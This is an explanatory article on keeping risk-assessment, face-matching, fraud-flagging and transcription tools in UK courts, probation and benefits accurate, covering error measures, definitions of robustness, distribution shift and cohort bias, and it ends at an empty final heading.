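# Keeping AI systems accurate in courts, policing and other high-stakes public decisions under attack, user error and changing conditions

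## Where public bodies use AI and how its errors are measured

Courts, police forces, probation services and benefit offices use artificial intelligence (AI) and older statistical tools to estimate risk, check identity, select claims for investigation and handle case records. An official usually makes the final decision, but the output affects which cases they look at and what they expect to find. A wrong output can help keep someone in custody, delay a payment or leave a dangerous person unsupervised. Engineers call a tool robust if it stays accurate under attack, user error and changing conditions. How robust a tool is depends partly on what it is used for.

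There is no universally accepted definition of AI. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a RAND study for the US Council on Criminal Justice, defines it broadly as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, with varying degrees of autonomy. The study sorts AI tools by function into five groups, running from risk assessment to training and treatment. Sorting them by what they produce is more helpful for studying errors. The output may be a risk score, a face match, a flag on a claim or a piece of text.

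### Risk scores: OASys and its planned replacement

A risk score is an estimate of how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend or miss a court date. In England and Wales, most such scores come from the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) has used since the early 2000s. For a full assessment, a prison or probation officer gathers information on matters such as housing, work, drug use, relationships and temper. OASys then feeds some of this information, along with the person's age and criminal record, into formulas, each for a different kind of reoffending.

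The most general formula is the All Reoffending Predictor (ARP), which HMPPS until recently called the Offender Group Reconviction Scale. *UK*, an investigation by the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, lists the inputs to the scale's third version: gender, age at the current conviction, age at first sanction, number of previous sanctions and type of offence. The scale gives the percentage chance of a proven reoffence, meaning one that ends in a conviction, within one year and within two. Staff completed 9,420 OASys assessments in one week of January 2025.

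Statewatch says the scores inform decisions including bail, sentencing, the choice of prison and access to rehabilitation programmes. Official rules confirm some of these uses. HMPPS's *Probation Court Services Policy Framework* (2026) requires the author of every pre-sentence report, which advises a court before sentencing, to calculate the ARP and a separate score for serious reoffending. The ARP helps to show whether the person is suitable for an accredited programme. Under HMPPS's *Interim Guidance on Case Allocation processes* (2026), the serious-reoffending score passes automatically from OASys into the probation case system, which uses it in calculating whether to assign the case normal or enhanced resources.

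Risk scores began to count for more in probation on 1 October 2026, when new supervision rules took effect. In *Implementation of the Sentencing Act 2026 and associated changes to probation practice*, the Chief Probation Officer told charities that the intensity of supervision would follow assessed risk, need and likelihood of reoffending more explicitly than before (Thornden-Edwards, 2026). The new model has seven tiers, and Barrow and Matthews (2026) listed "increased weighting of actuarial tools in tier allocation" among its features in a conference presentation. Some people on standard fixed-length sentences now have no active supervision in the final stage, but those whom probation staff assess as most likely to reoffend are supervised to the end. Overestimating someone's likelihood of reoffending can therefore add months of appointments and checks, while underestimating it can end supervision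 for someone who goes on to commit a crime. The Ministry of Justice counted 248,568 people under probation supervision at the end of 2025, so even a low error rate affects thousands.

HMPPS intends to retire OASys. The Ministry of Justice confirmed in a freedom-of-information response that a project named Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS) was developing the replacement, with a national rollout due in 2026. Only part of ARNS appears to be in national service so far, and risk scoring still appears to happen in OASys. HMPPS's *Prisons and probation*, a progress page with entries up to September 2026, records the launch of the Sentence Plan component in April but no launch of a risk-scoring component. HMPPS's *Case Allocation* (2014), as revised in February 2026, requires staff to make every serious-reoffending calculation in OASys.

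### Face matches, claim flags and text

Face-matching software converts each image into a string of numbers and measures how similar two strings are. If the similarity passes a set threshold, it reports a match. Police forces use the software to look for wanted people in crowds, where a false match can lead officers to stop the wrong person. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* describes an online check-in service for people on probation. The service compares a video from the person with a photograph on file and recommends whether to accept the match, and a practitioner then verifies it. A false match would let somebody else check in for the person on probation, while a missed match could make it look as if someone who complied had not.

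Benefit and tax authorities use models to choose which claims to examine. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, has used machine learning to flag possibly fraudulent requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans against a first benefit payment. Staff review the flagged requests. Flagging an honest claimant may delay money they need for rent or food, while missing a fraud costs the taxpayer money.

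Probation staff in England and Wales now use large language models, the AI models behind chatbots, for several jobs. The search function in nDelius, the case management system, finds relevant notes even when the officer's wording differs from the note's or a word is misspelled. Justice Transcribe, a tool the Ministry built in-house, turns recorded supervision meetings into transcripts, summaries and structured records. It has reached more than 12,000 probation officers, who used it to summarise over 1.5 million meetings between 7 October 2025 and 14 September 2026. The courts are piloting a related tool that drafts notes from interviews for pre-sentence reports, and the practitioner then corrects the notes.

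Warren and colleagues rate the risks to fairness from using AI for administrative work as comparatively low, but found that criminal justice agencies had been slow to adopt it. Probation in England and Wales has adopted it quickly, and its experience casts some doubt on how separate administrative work is from risk assessment. An officer may file an AI-generated meeting summary as an administrative record, and six months later another officer may read it while answering the OASys questions about drugs or temper. If the summary attributes a relative's threat to the person on probation, the mistake can affect that person's risk score.

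There is little public evidence on how often this happens. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) estimates a saving of roughly 200,000 hours across 1.2 million meetings by assuming ten minutes saved per meeting. It gives no error rate, and the estimate does not account for the quality of the summaries. In *Criminal Proceedings*, a written answer to Parliament, justice minister Sackman (2026) reported "strong accuracy" from tests of AI transcription in the immigration and asylum tribunal. A mistake in a fluent transcript is very hard to prove without the recording. The New Law Journal reported that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants courts to keep the audio so that people can check transcripts against it.

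### Whether OASys counts as AI

Writers disagree about whether OASys is AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) states that OASys "does not incorporate AI" and contrasts its statistical scoring with machine learning. HM Inspectorate of Probation commissioned and published the paper, but the views are those of the four academics and not necessarily the inspectorate's policy. Statewatch calls OASys an AI system and says that it uses machine learning, in which a computer learns from data and adapts how it works.

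Neither description quite fits. Several of the OASys predictors, including those for violence, are logistic regressions. A logistic regression gives each factor a weight, adds up the weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. Ministry analysts set the weights by following past offenders through police records and finding the values that best matched who reoffended. To that extent the formula learns from data, but its weights then stay fixed until analysts revise them, so Statewatch's description of a system that adapts is misleading. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues' description is inconsistent with their own introduction, which counts "statistical prediction models" as a form of AI, because a logistic regression is one of these models.

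Whether a tool is labelled AI matters less for accuracy than the dispute suggests. Simple formulas and machine-learning models are both based on patterns in past cases, and both become less accurate when new cases follow different patterns. Both also depend on the data staff enter, and both produce a number that officials may trust too much or ignore.

More complex models are not necessarily much more accurate. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 274,811 people with convictions to predict who would be convicted of serious violence over the following nine years. The models were built for research, and HMPPS does not use them. The study compared a logistic regression with two machine-learning methods, using a measure that is higher when a model finds the few people who are later convicted without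 flagging many others. For men, random guessing would score about 0.045, while the logistic regression scored 0.137 and the machine-learning models scored 0.139 and 0.140. All three scored higher than the formula now in use, which suggests that better variables improved accuracy more than a newer method did.

Analysts can read the weights in a logistic regression directly, and HM Prison and Probation Service has deliberately kept the criminal-history inputs simple enough for staff to count in their heads. More complex models can be harder to inspect, and a language model can make up statements, which a regression cannot do.

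### Counting the errors

A tool that flags people as likely to offend can flag someone who would not have offended (a false positive) or miss someone who would have (a false negative). The number of each depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population in which the predicted event happens.

In a hypothetical example, 10% of 1,000 defendants would offend if released. A tool correctly flags 70% of those 100 people and wrongly flags 20% of the other 900.

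| | Would offend | Would not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tool flags 250 people, and only 70 of them (28%) would offend. That surprises many people, since a tool that catches 70% of offenders sounds as if its flags should usually be right. The explanation lies in the sizes of the two groups: a fifth of 900 is far more than seven-tenths of 100. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of offenders caught and *f* the share of non-offenders wrongly flagged, the proportion of flags that are correct is

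*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With a base rate of 5% and the same *s* and *f*, the proportion falls to about 16%. At 30% it rises to 60%. If a court adopts a tool from a place with a more serious caseload, and so a higher base rate, the tool's flags may therefore be correct much less often, even with the same software.

Many tools produce a score and leave someone else to decide what score triggers a flag. Analysts judge scores on calibration and discrimination, both defined in *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024), the Ministry's own check of its predictors. Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual rates, so about 20% of people scored at 20% should have the outcome. Discrimination here means the ability to rank higher-risk people above lower-risk people, not prejudice. Analysts often express it as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly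 chosen person who offended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The table can illustrate both. Suppose the tool gives every flagged person a score of 28% and everyone else 4%. Those are the true rates in the two groups (70 of 250 and 30 of 750), so the tool is perfectly calibrated. If we count ties as half, the AUC is 0.75. Doubling every score, to 56% and 8%, leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the tool then predicts twice as much offending as will occur. A tool can therefore rank people well but give them the wrong probabilities, as Craik and colleagues found with one of the Ministry's predictors of sexual reoffending. This matters most where a rule attaches a consequence to a fixed percentage.

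Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a tool gets right, is the figure people quote most often, but it is the least informative of these measures when the event is rare. The tool in the table is right for 790 people in 1,000, or 79%. A tool that never flagged anybody would be right for 900 but would be useless. Setchi and colleagues' best model for men was 93.5% accurate on cases it had not seen before. Since only 4.5% of the men went on to a conviction for serious violence, flagging nobody would have scored about 95.5%. When the model did flag a man, it was right 18% of the time, and the published figures imply that it missed roughly four in five of those who went on to offend. It still did far better than chance at predicting serious violence, which is rare and often depends on situations that cannot be foreseen from a person's file.

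Accuracy also gives the two kinds of error equal weight, though hardly anyone thinks they are equally bad. A false positive harms the person assessed, through lost liberty or closer supervision, while a false negative harms a future victim. Lowering the threshold for a flag reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Suppose a lower threshold let the tool in the table catch 85 of the 100 offenders but made it wrongly flag 360 of the other 900. Accuracy would drop from 79% to 62.5%. The change would prevent 15 misses but add 180 wrong flags, so it would be worth making only for someone who thinks a miss is more than 12 times as bad as a wrong flag. Many people would accept that ratio if a flag meant one extra appointment and the missed offence were a stabbing, but few would if a flag meant months in a cell and the missed offence were shoplifting.

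Even these counts depend on what is recorded. The OASys predictors forecast convictions, so a person they flag who offends but is never caught looks like a false positive. So does a person they flag correctly who then stays out of trouble with a probation officer's help.

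## What it means for a system to be robust

A robust system operates "reliably and accurately, even in difficult or uncertain conditions", according to *SAFE-D Principles (text only)* (2025) by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Examples of such conditions include adversarial attacks, user errors and problems with how the system learns from its environment. The Institute also considers good documentation crucial to keeping data, models and systems robust, especially when staff change. The five SAFE-D principles are sustainability, which includes robustness, accountability, fairness, explainability and data responsibility. They form the ethics framework for AI and data science that the Ministry of Justice published in June 2025, after several years of work with the Institute.

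Taken literally, the example about learning covers only systems that keep learning while in use. It would leave out fixed formulas such as those in OASys, even when the people they score have changed. The Institute deals with such changes under data responsibility, where it warns that outdated data may not reflect current conditions, but engineers usually treat them as part of robustness. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for instance, describes robustness as how well a system works on cases that differ from its training data. It makes sense to read the Institute's "difficult or uncertain conditions" as including such changes.

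The Institute describes the principles as goals for discussion, not rules. *Principles to Practice* (2025), the Ministry of Justice blog post that launched the framework, calls it "version one". Staff have tried it on several projects, including the Violence in Prisons Estimator, which estimates how many violent incidents each prisoner may be involved in over the next year. The data scientist in charge says the process helped the team develop monitoring plans. The post gives no figure for how well the Estimator performs with bad data or a changing prison population, and the Institute's definition does not explain how to calculate one.

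### Robustness and its neighbours

The Institute defines reliability, accuracy, safety and security separately from robustness. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the same five terms.

| Term | Alan Turing Institute | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Operates reliably and accurately in difficult or uncertain conditions | Maintains its level of performance in a variety of circumstances |
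| Reliability | Performs exactly as its designers intended | Performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions |
| Accuracy | The percentage of cases with a correct output | The closeness of results to the true or accepted values |
| Safety | Concerns long-term use and impact as well as operation | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions |
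| Security | Prevents unauthorised changes, protects confidential information and stays available to authorised users | Prevents unauthorised access and use, and maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability |

NIST is revising the parent document, its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Removing them should not affect these definitions.

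A system can have some of these qualities and lack others. A risk tool is secure if no outsider can get into its database, but a defendant can still fool it by lying at interview. A fraud model can correctly flag a claim and still be unsafe if the family has no money for food while staff investigate.

In a draft on testing neural networks, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines robustness more ambitiously, as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". ISO also notes that an existing standard treats robustness as one component of reliability. The Turing Institute instead treats reliability, along with accuracy, as a requirement for robustness. A public body that asks suppliers for a "reliable" tool should therefore define that term.

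### Ordinary error and robust error

Analysts usually measure a tool's error on past cases that they did not use to build it. As Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, explain, this is a good estimate of future error only if future cases resemble past ones. Let *P* be the expected mix of cases and *L* the loss, meaning the penalty for each answer (in the simplest version, 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right). Then

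ordinary error = the average of *L* over cases from *P*.

Robust error depends on a further choice: a set *U* of conditions that the tool might meet. Each condition *Q* in the set is a mix of cases, complete with whatever lies, typing mistakes or population changes go with it. Then

robust error = the largest value, over every *Q* in *U*, of the average of *L* over cases from *Q*.

If *U* contains only *P*, the two errors are equal. Adding conditions can raise the robust error but never lower it. Almost any tool can therefore look robust if a supplier chooses a small set, or hopeless if a critic chooses a large one. ISO's draft tells developers to first specify the changes that the system should withstand, and to fix a pass mark before testing. This is much less demanding than ISO's "any circumstances" taken literally. Those circumstances would include a day on which a court saw only people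 the tool gets wrong, so every imperfect tool would have a robust error of 100%.

For attacks, the set contains everything an attacker with stated abilities could do. NIST (2026) has published a draft classification of attacks that covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which all help to define the set. For example, a defendant may be able to hide drug use in an interview but not alter a police record. For user error, the set contains the mistakes staff make and how often they make them. Assuming the most damaging mistake on every form would be unrealistic, because staff, unlike attackers, are not trying to defeat the tool. For distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the cases it is now used on, the set is a range of populations.

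The hypothetical tool from earlier catches 70% of the people who would offend and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, in a court where the base rate is 10%. In the attack scenario, 20 of the 70 correctly flagged people in every 1,000 defendants get below the threshold by hiding drug use. In the user error scenario, 5% of records have wrong entries, and the tool flags half of the people with those records, whether or not they would offend. In the shift scenario, the base rate ranges from 5% to 30%. The last column counts a missed offender as ten times as bad as a wrong flag.

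| Condition | Overall error | Offenders caught | Flags that are correct | Cost per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cases | 21% | 70% | 28% | 480 |
| Attack | 23% | 50% | 22% | 680 |
| User error | 22.5% | 69% | 26% | 504 |
| Shift to a 5% base rate | 20.5% | 70% | 16% | 340 |
| Shift to a 30% base rate | 23% | 70% | 60% | 1,040 |

Measured by overall error, which barely changes, the tool is robust to every condition in the table. But the attack sharply reduces the share of offenders caught, and the cost more than doubles at a base rate of 30% because there are more offenders to miss. These conditions can also occur together, and ISO's draft requires tests of meaningful combinations.

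Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, accordingly separate "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". Freiesleben and Grote's definition has four parts: a target *T* that should stay stable, something that may change, a domain *D* of permitted changes and a tolerance *α*. The target is robust if

*d*(*T*, *Tₘ*) ≤ *α* for every change *m* in *D*,

where *Tₘ* is the target after the change and *d* measures how far it has moved. With a tolerance of three percentage points on overall error, the tool in the table passes. With a tolerance of ten points on the share of offenders caught, it fails.

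The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness in high-risk systems but gives no number, and Tamponi and colleagues criticise it for leaving the definition and the tests underspecified. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) leaves developers to find their own numerical threshold. The right threshold depends on the use, so some freedom is unavoidable, but anyone who calls a system robust should state the measure, conditions and tolerance they are using.

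### Stable but useless, faithful but wrong

Suppose a tool gives every defendant a score of 10%. Nobody can manipulate it, and no typing mistake affects it. It has what ISO's draft calls stability, which is unchanged output when the input changes in specified ways. It also meets the condition in Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*. For a system *D* and any two inputs *x* and *x′*,

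if *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*, then *d*(*D*(*x*), *D*(*x′*)) ≤ *δ*.

In words, inputs that differ by no more than *ε* must produce outputs that differ by no more than *δ*. When the inputs describe people, this is also a definition of individual fairness, that similar people should receive similar treatment. A useless tool can satisfy the condition, because it doesn't require outputs to be correct. Even a test for falling performance might miss the problem, because the tool's AUC is already at chance, 0.5, in every court. A test of robustness therefore needs a minimum level of performance as well as a limit on change. The tool's calibration is also unstable, because its 10% score is well calibrated where the base rate is 10% and badly calibrated where it is 30%.

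A stability requirement that is too strict also makes a tool useless. Suppose one conviction more or less must never change whether the tool flags someone. A person with no convictions must then get the same result as a person with one, who must get the same result as a person with two, and so on up to twenty. If the tool considers only convictions, it must flag everybody or nobody. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves more generally that if steps below a fixed size connect all realistic inputs, and no such step may change a behaviour, then the system shows that behaviour for all of those inputs or none. So any useful tool with a threshold will treat some nearly identical people differently. A workable standard can let scores change slightly, as Gupta and colleagues' *δ* does, or accept that a small proportion of flags near the threshold will be unstable.

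The opposite problem arises when a program correctly runs a mistaken formula. Suppose analysts find that the risk of reoffending falls with age, but somebody leaves a minus sign out of the specification. The programmers code the specification as written, and the program consistently gives older people higher scores. Under the Turing Institute's explanation of reliability, this program could count as either reliable or unreliable, because it follows "the specifications it was programmed with" but does not perform as its designers intended.

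The second reading is more useful because it identifies who has to fix what. Programmers can find where a program departs from its specification by comparing the two, but that check will never reveal an error in the specification itself. To find one, someone has to compare the scores with what people went on to do. NIST calls this validation, meaning objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use. A program with a wrong specification may be equally bad everywhere, so a test that looks only for a drop in performance could pass it. It would not be robust under the Institute's definition, which also requires accuracy.

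A tool can also be accurate overall but poor in one court. Suppose 900 cases come from city courts, where the tool is wrong 10% of the time, and 100 come from a rural court, where it is wrong 40% of the time. Its overall error is 13%. Nobody has attacked the tool and the population has not changed, so this looks like a performance problem. ISO's draft treats comparing subgroups as performance analysis, but regards a change in their proportions as a robustness concern. If court closures led to half the cases coming from the rural court, overall error would rise to 25%, even though the tool was as accurate in each court as before. If *U* includes the rural court on its own, the robust error is 40%, which is also the figure that matters to a defendant there. Analysts can usefully divide the cases only so far, though, because in a group of five people a single mistake produces an error rate of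 20%.

### Why average accuracy is not enough for decisions about liberty

The argument that tools affecting liberty need to be robust, as well as accurate on average, has five premises.

1. A wrong decision about liberty can do serious harm that nobody can fully reverse. A court cannot give back months in custody or undo an assault by someone it released.
2. Each person meets the tool under particular conditions, such as one court, one officer's data entry and one year's caseload.
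3. Errors can cluster under some of those conditions, and an average can hide the cluster.
4. Public bodies can foresee many of the conditions and test for them before relying on the tool.
5. A public body with power to compel people owes each of them an acceptable risk of error in their own circumstances. It cannot justify a high risk for one person by pointing to a low risk for others.

It follows that the public body should show that the tool's error is acceptable across the foreseeable conditions.

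The first premise is much stronger for custody than for an extra probation appointment, so the tolerance can reasonably vary with the decision. Medicine offers good evidence for the third premise. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic eye disease during its development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many images because clinics had taken them in poor lighting. The fourth premise has limits, since nobody can list every future attack.

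The fifth premise is the most controversial. Someone who cares only about total harm would accept a bad result in one court if that reduced the total. But even that person needs to know how much harm the tool will do in use, and the average from a test may be a poor guide. Grote, Genin and Sullivan observe in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models that are accurate in training often fail in use. The first four premises are therefore enough to justify testing for robustness. The fifth is needed only for the stronger claim that a good average cannot excuse a bad result in one place.

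### Comparison with human decision-makers

Human decision-makers are inconsistent too, so it might seem unfair to demand robustness from a tool. Two officers can read the same file differently, and one officer can judge similar cases differently on different days. NIST describes human cognitive biases as "omnipresent in decision-making processes". A formula at least gives the same score whenever staff enter the same facts. If a tool is wrong in 40% of rural cases but officials without it would be wrong in 45%, withdrawing it would lead to more errors.

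This is a good reason to compare a tool with the people it assists instead of with perfection, but the comparison has to be made under the same conditions. Suppose officials working alone are wrong 25% of the time in both the city and the rural courts. The tool's overall error rate of 13% seems to favour using it everywhere, but it beats the officials only in the city. In the rural court, it is wrong 40% of the time. The eye-disease model is a real example of this problem.

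Since an official usually makes the final decision, the best comparison is between officials who use the tool and officials who do not. NIST recommends that measures of accuracy take into account how people and AI systems work together. Consistency does more harm when a tool is wrong, because a wrong weight in a national formula affects every court that uses it, while an eccentric officer affects only one caseload. A tool may also inherit human inconsistency, because, as the Turing Institute warns, a model trained on biased human decisions will repeat the bias.

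### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Guarding against bad conditions can also make a tool less accurate in normal ones. NIST accepts that accuracy and robustness can be in tension. Freiesleben and Grote report that defences against adversarial attacks may harm ordinary performance by restricting the features a model can use, although researchers dispute how effective such defences are. Tamponi and colleagues note that batch normalisation, a technique for training neural networks, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack. This evidence comes mainly from neural networks, so it does not show how much accuracy a simple risk formula would lose.

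Choosing a system for its worst-case performance can make it less accurate on average. For example, answers about drug use may help to predict reoffending, but people can lie about it. Suppose a formula that uses the answers is wrong in 20% of cases at courts where people answer honestly and in 35% at courts where coached lying is common, while a formula without them is wrong in 23% of cases everywhere. The second formula is better in the worst case. But if a share *q* of cases comes from courts with coached lying, the first formula's average error is 20% + 15% × *q*, which exceeds 23% only when *q* is more than a fifth. Below that level, removing the answers would cause more mistakes than it prevented, many of them in the cases of people who had told the truth.

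The protection may also be short-lived. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance research, find that defences designed for fixed attacks often work less well against new ones. They recommend always reporting performance with and without an attack, which lets a public body see how much performance it would give up in normal use for the protection. The conditions a system is meant to withstand should also be realistic, because nobody should accept extra errors every day to prevent a very unlikely event.

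Not every improvement in robustness reduces ordinary accuracy. Larger and more varied training data can improve both, as can a form that rejects impossible dates of birth. ISO's draft also allows organisations to achieve robustness through procedures, such as handing a case to a human operator when the system detects unusual conditions. A court could keep the drug answers in the formula and have staff check doubtful ones against test results or treatment records. This would take staff time, and it would work only if someone noticed which answers were doubtful.

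## Distribution shift: when new cases differ from the data behind the model

Distribution shift can make a model inaccurate even when nobody attacks it and staff fill in every form correctly. Analysts can correct for some shifts with simple arithmetic, but the same arithmetic gives wrong answers for others, so they first need to work out what has changed.

### What can change

Let *x* be the facts a tool uses about a person, such as age and previous convictions, and let the outcome *y* be 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if not. *P*(*x*) is the share of people with each combination of facts, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the outcome for people with those facts. *P*₁ refers to the data behind the model and *P*₂ to the new cases.

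Sometimes only the mix of people changes, which statisticians call covariate shift:

*P*₂(*x*) ≠ *P*₁(*x*), but *P*₂(*y* | *x*) = *P*₁(*y* | *x*).

Suppose a police operation against car theft brings many more men under 21 into a court, and each is as likely to offend on bail as a man of the same age and record was before. The tool will correctly give more high scores. Its scores will become less accurate only if the model already estimated young men's risk badly, which is quite likely if the old data contained few of them.

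In a base-rate shift, also called label shift, the event becomes more or less common, but the people who experience it look the same as before, and so do the people who do not:

*P*₂(*y*) ≠ *P*₁(*y*), but *P*₂(*x* | *y*) = *P*₁(*x* | *y*).

For example, suppose face-matching software recognises 90% of wanted people and wrongly matches one in 1,000 of everyone else. Outside a court where one passer-by in 500 is wanted, about 64% of its matches are correct. At a football ground where one person in 50,000 is wanted, fewer than 2% are correct, with the same cameras and threshold.

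The link between the facts and the outcome can change too, which statisticians call concept shift:

*P*₂(*y* | *x*) ≠ *P*₁(*y* | *x*).

If a court starts sending text reminders, a defendant who has missed two hearings becomes less likely to miss the next one. The reminders don't change the defendant's record, so the tool gives the same score as before. A base-rate shift also changes *P*(*y* | *x*), but by a fixed rule that analysts can calculate. Concept shift here means any change in *P*(*y* | *x*) that does not follow that rule.

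Real changes often combine all three kinds of shift, which differ in how soon anyone can notice them. A court can see a new mix of people straight away because staff enter the facts at the start of a case. A change in how those facts relate to outcomes can be seen only once the outcomes are known, which takes months or years.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

The hypothetical tool from earlier flags 70% of the people who would offend and 20% of those who would not. Suppose the base rate among its 1,000 defendants falls from 10% to 3%, and nothing else changes.

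| | Would offend | Would not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 21 | 194 | 215 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 776 | 785 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Only about 10% of the people flagged would now offend, compared with 28% before. Offending has fallen by 70%, but the number of flags has fallen by only 14%, from 250 to 215. A manager who watched only the number of flags could easily miss the change.

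Analysts can correct the scores by working in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a score of 30% means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If *b* is the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

odds of offending for a person with facts *x* = [*P*(*x* | *y* = 1) / *P*(*x* | *y* = 0)] × [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

In a pure base-rate shift the first bracket stays the same. Only the second changes, so

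new odds = old odds × [*b*₂ / (1 − *b*₂)] / [*b*₁ / (1 − *b*₁)].

Here the multiplier is (0.03/0.97) / (0.10/0.90), or about 0.28. A 30% score has odds of 0.43, which become 0.12, so the score should now be about 11%. The same calculation turns the old 28% for flagged people into 9.8%, which matches the 21 out of 215 in the table. Multiplying the scores themselves by the change in the base rate would be simpler but unsafe, because it can produce probabilities above 100%. For example, if the base rate tripled, a 40% score would become 120%.

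The correction is valid only if the mix of ages, records and other facts is the same as in the old data, both among offenders and among non-offenders. The old scores must also have been well calibrated, and both base rates must measure the same event. If the old rate is based on arrests and the new one on charges, the correction will lower everybody's score even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

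The new base rate can be hard to establish, because a court observes offending on bail only among the people it releases. If the shift really is a pure base-rate shift, analysts can estimate the rate from the share of people flagged, *g*, without waiting for outcomes. With *s* as the share of offenders caught and *f* as the share of non-offenders wrongly flagged,

*b*₂ = (*g* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.215 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 3%.

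But with 1,000 defendants, chance alone can easily move *g* by 2.5 percentage points and the estimate by five, so the court could not reliably tell a base rate of 3% from one of 8%.

### Reweighting old data

If the mix of people has changed, analysts can rebuild the model from the old records but count some more heavily than others. The weight for a record with facts *x* is

*w*(*x*) = *P*₂(*x*) / *P*₁(*x*).

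Suppose people under 25 made up 20% of the old data but make up 40% of the new caseload. Each of their old records gets a weight of 2, and every other record gets a weight of 0.75. The model then fits the new mix of people without anyone collecting new outcomes.

Reweighting works only if the old data include every kind of person in the new caseload. No weight can make up for having no records of women, for example. Having very few records is nearly as bad. Suppose 100 of 10,000 old records come from rural courts, and the tool moves to an area where half of the cases are rural. Each rural record must then count 50 times. The 10,000 weighted records contain only about as much information as 400 unweighted ones, by the standard measure (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². A few odd cases among the 100 could distort the scores of everyone in the rural courts.

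Reweighting by *x* also assumes that the link between facts and outcome has stayed the same. If someone missed a hearing in 2015 because nobody reminded them, the reweighted data still shows a missed hearing, even if courts now send reminders.

### Cohort bias in Chicago

There is good evidence that the link can change within a decade or so. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) used data on 1,057 people from a representative sample of children in Chicago neighbourhoods. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s. They call any systematic gap between the younger group's predicted and actual arrests "cohort bias".

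One model was a logistic regression with six kinds of risk factor: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the person's caregiver. Another used 35 factors and a method called the lasso, which shrinks the weights to avoid fitting noise.

| | Six kinds of factor | 35 factors |
|---|---|---|
| AUC in the older group | 0.726 | 0.730 |
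| AUC in the younger group | 0.669 | 0.712 |
| Calibration slope in the older group | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope in the younger group | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction of arrest in the younger group | 89% | 56% |

The calibration slope compares actual with predicted arrests, and a perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1. With a slope of 0.53, a predicted chance of 40% corresponds to an actual rate of about 21%. The predictions are therefore 1/0.53, or 1.89, times the actual rate, which makes them 89% too high. Two other methods, including a random forest, a more flexible machine-learning method, gave similar results. The AUC fell much less than calibration, especially for the larger model, so an analyst who checked only how well the models ranked people could have missed most of the problem.

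The ranking suffered as well. Montana and colleagues trained further models on the younger group and compared the people each set of models placed in the top quarter for risk. On average, the two lists shared only 53% of their members, ranging from 44% to 64%. Random lists would share 25%. The researchers attribute the low overlap to cohort bias, because different models trained on the older group agreed on 65% to 98% of that group's top quarter. But those models all learned from the same people. Models trained on two separate samples of this size would disagree somewhat by chance, even if nothing had changed between the cohorts. The 53% therefore probably overstates the effect of social change, though chance is a less likely explanation for the overprediction.

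Overprediction also appeared within each racial group. With the smaller model, the slopes for the younger group were 0.45 for white people and others, 0.60 for Black people and 0.49 for Latinos, which means it overpredicted arrest by roughly 122%, 67% and 104%. A change in the sample's racial make-up cannot explain this. The problem also wasn't confined to people at low risk. When the researchers added arrests at 17 or 18 to the models and predicted arrests from 19 to 24, the slopes improved to 0.60 and 0.74, but the models still overpredicted by about 67% and 35%.

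Other changes in the mix of people do not seem to explain it either. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) had already studied the same 1,057 people in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*. The older group's odds of following a path of moderate arrests, rather than almost none, were about three times those of the younger group. After adjustment for self-control, family welfare receipt, sex, race and immigrant generation, the ratio rose to more than four. It should have fallen if the older group had simply contained more people with these risk factors.

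Chicago itself changed. Robert Sampson, who worked on both studies, writes in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (2026) that drug arrests in the city fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020, while violence and children's exposure to lead also declined. Less drug enforcement cannot be the whole explanation, because Montana and colleagues got nearly identical results when they left drug arrests out. They cite an earlier analysis that attributed the difference between the cohorts in roughly equal parts to changes in behaviour and in policing.

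### Why correcting the base rate is not enough

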